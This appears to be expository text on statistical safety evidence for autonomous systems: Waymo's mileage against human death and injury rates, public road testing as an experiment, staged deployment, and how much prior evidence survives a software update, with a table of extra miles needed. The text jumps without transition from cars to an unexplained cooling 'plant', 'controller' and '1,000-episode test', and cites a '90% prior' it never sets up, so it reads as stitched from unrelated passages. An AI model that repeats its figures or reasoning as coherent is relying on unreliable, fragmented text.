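Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are much better evidence than its simulated ones, but they are too few to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the US average rate, human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. Human drivers would cause about 150 injuries over the same distance at their average rate, which is enough for a meaningful comparison. That comparison must also account for where the cars drive, because city streets differ from the national average.

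If only mass deployment can provide enough miles, some testing has to take place in public. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that this happens under the EU regulation, where on-road testing and surveillance after approval remove the boundary between testing and deployment and make the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

The arithmetic supports Eriksson's description. Approval may still be right, because human drivers also kill people and would keep doing so during a delay. But it matters how many people a new system can endanger before its operators notice a problem. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that addresses this with staged deployment, which begins with a small fleet and gradually justifies a larger one through operation without failures.

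### What happens to the evidence after an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that reliability tests must use the software version that the claim covers, and that every new version needs some road testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse that fault could make the system.

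Earlier miles still count for something if there are good reasons to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed under the 90% prior:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

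If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The strong prior belief was about the old version, and it supports the new one only as far as the assessor trusts the comparison. Even a perfect record for the old version cannot remove the remaining 20% of doubt, because the new version could still be worse than an excellent old one.

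Simulation is particularly useful here because tests can be repeated quickly. If each simulated day takes a second to run, the plant's engineers can repeat the 1,000-episode test with new seeds on one processor in 17 minutes.

The gap between simulator and plant depends on the controller, so the engineers also have to measure that gap again for a new controller, which is more expensive. They could first run the new controller on a few days with an operator present and compare the results with simulations of the same days.

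When the controller is replaced, more of the evidence for a simple safeguard remains valid. If the safeguard is a thermostat that starts a spare chiller, and it has not changed, the analysis of its wiring and switching temperature still holds. The thermostat's overall reliability may still change, because a new controller can fail in new ways. For example, if the new controller lets the building heat up twice as fast, the spare chiller may start too late. The engineers therefore have to repeat the simulated tests of the thermostat too.
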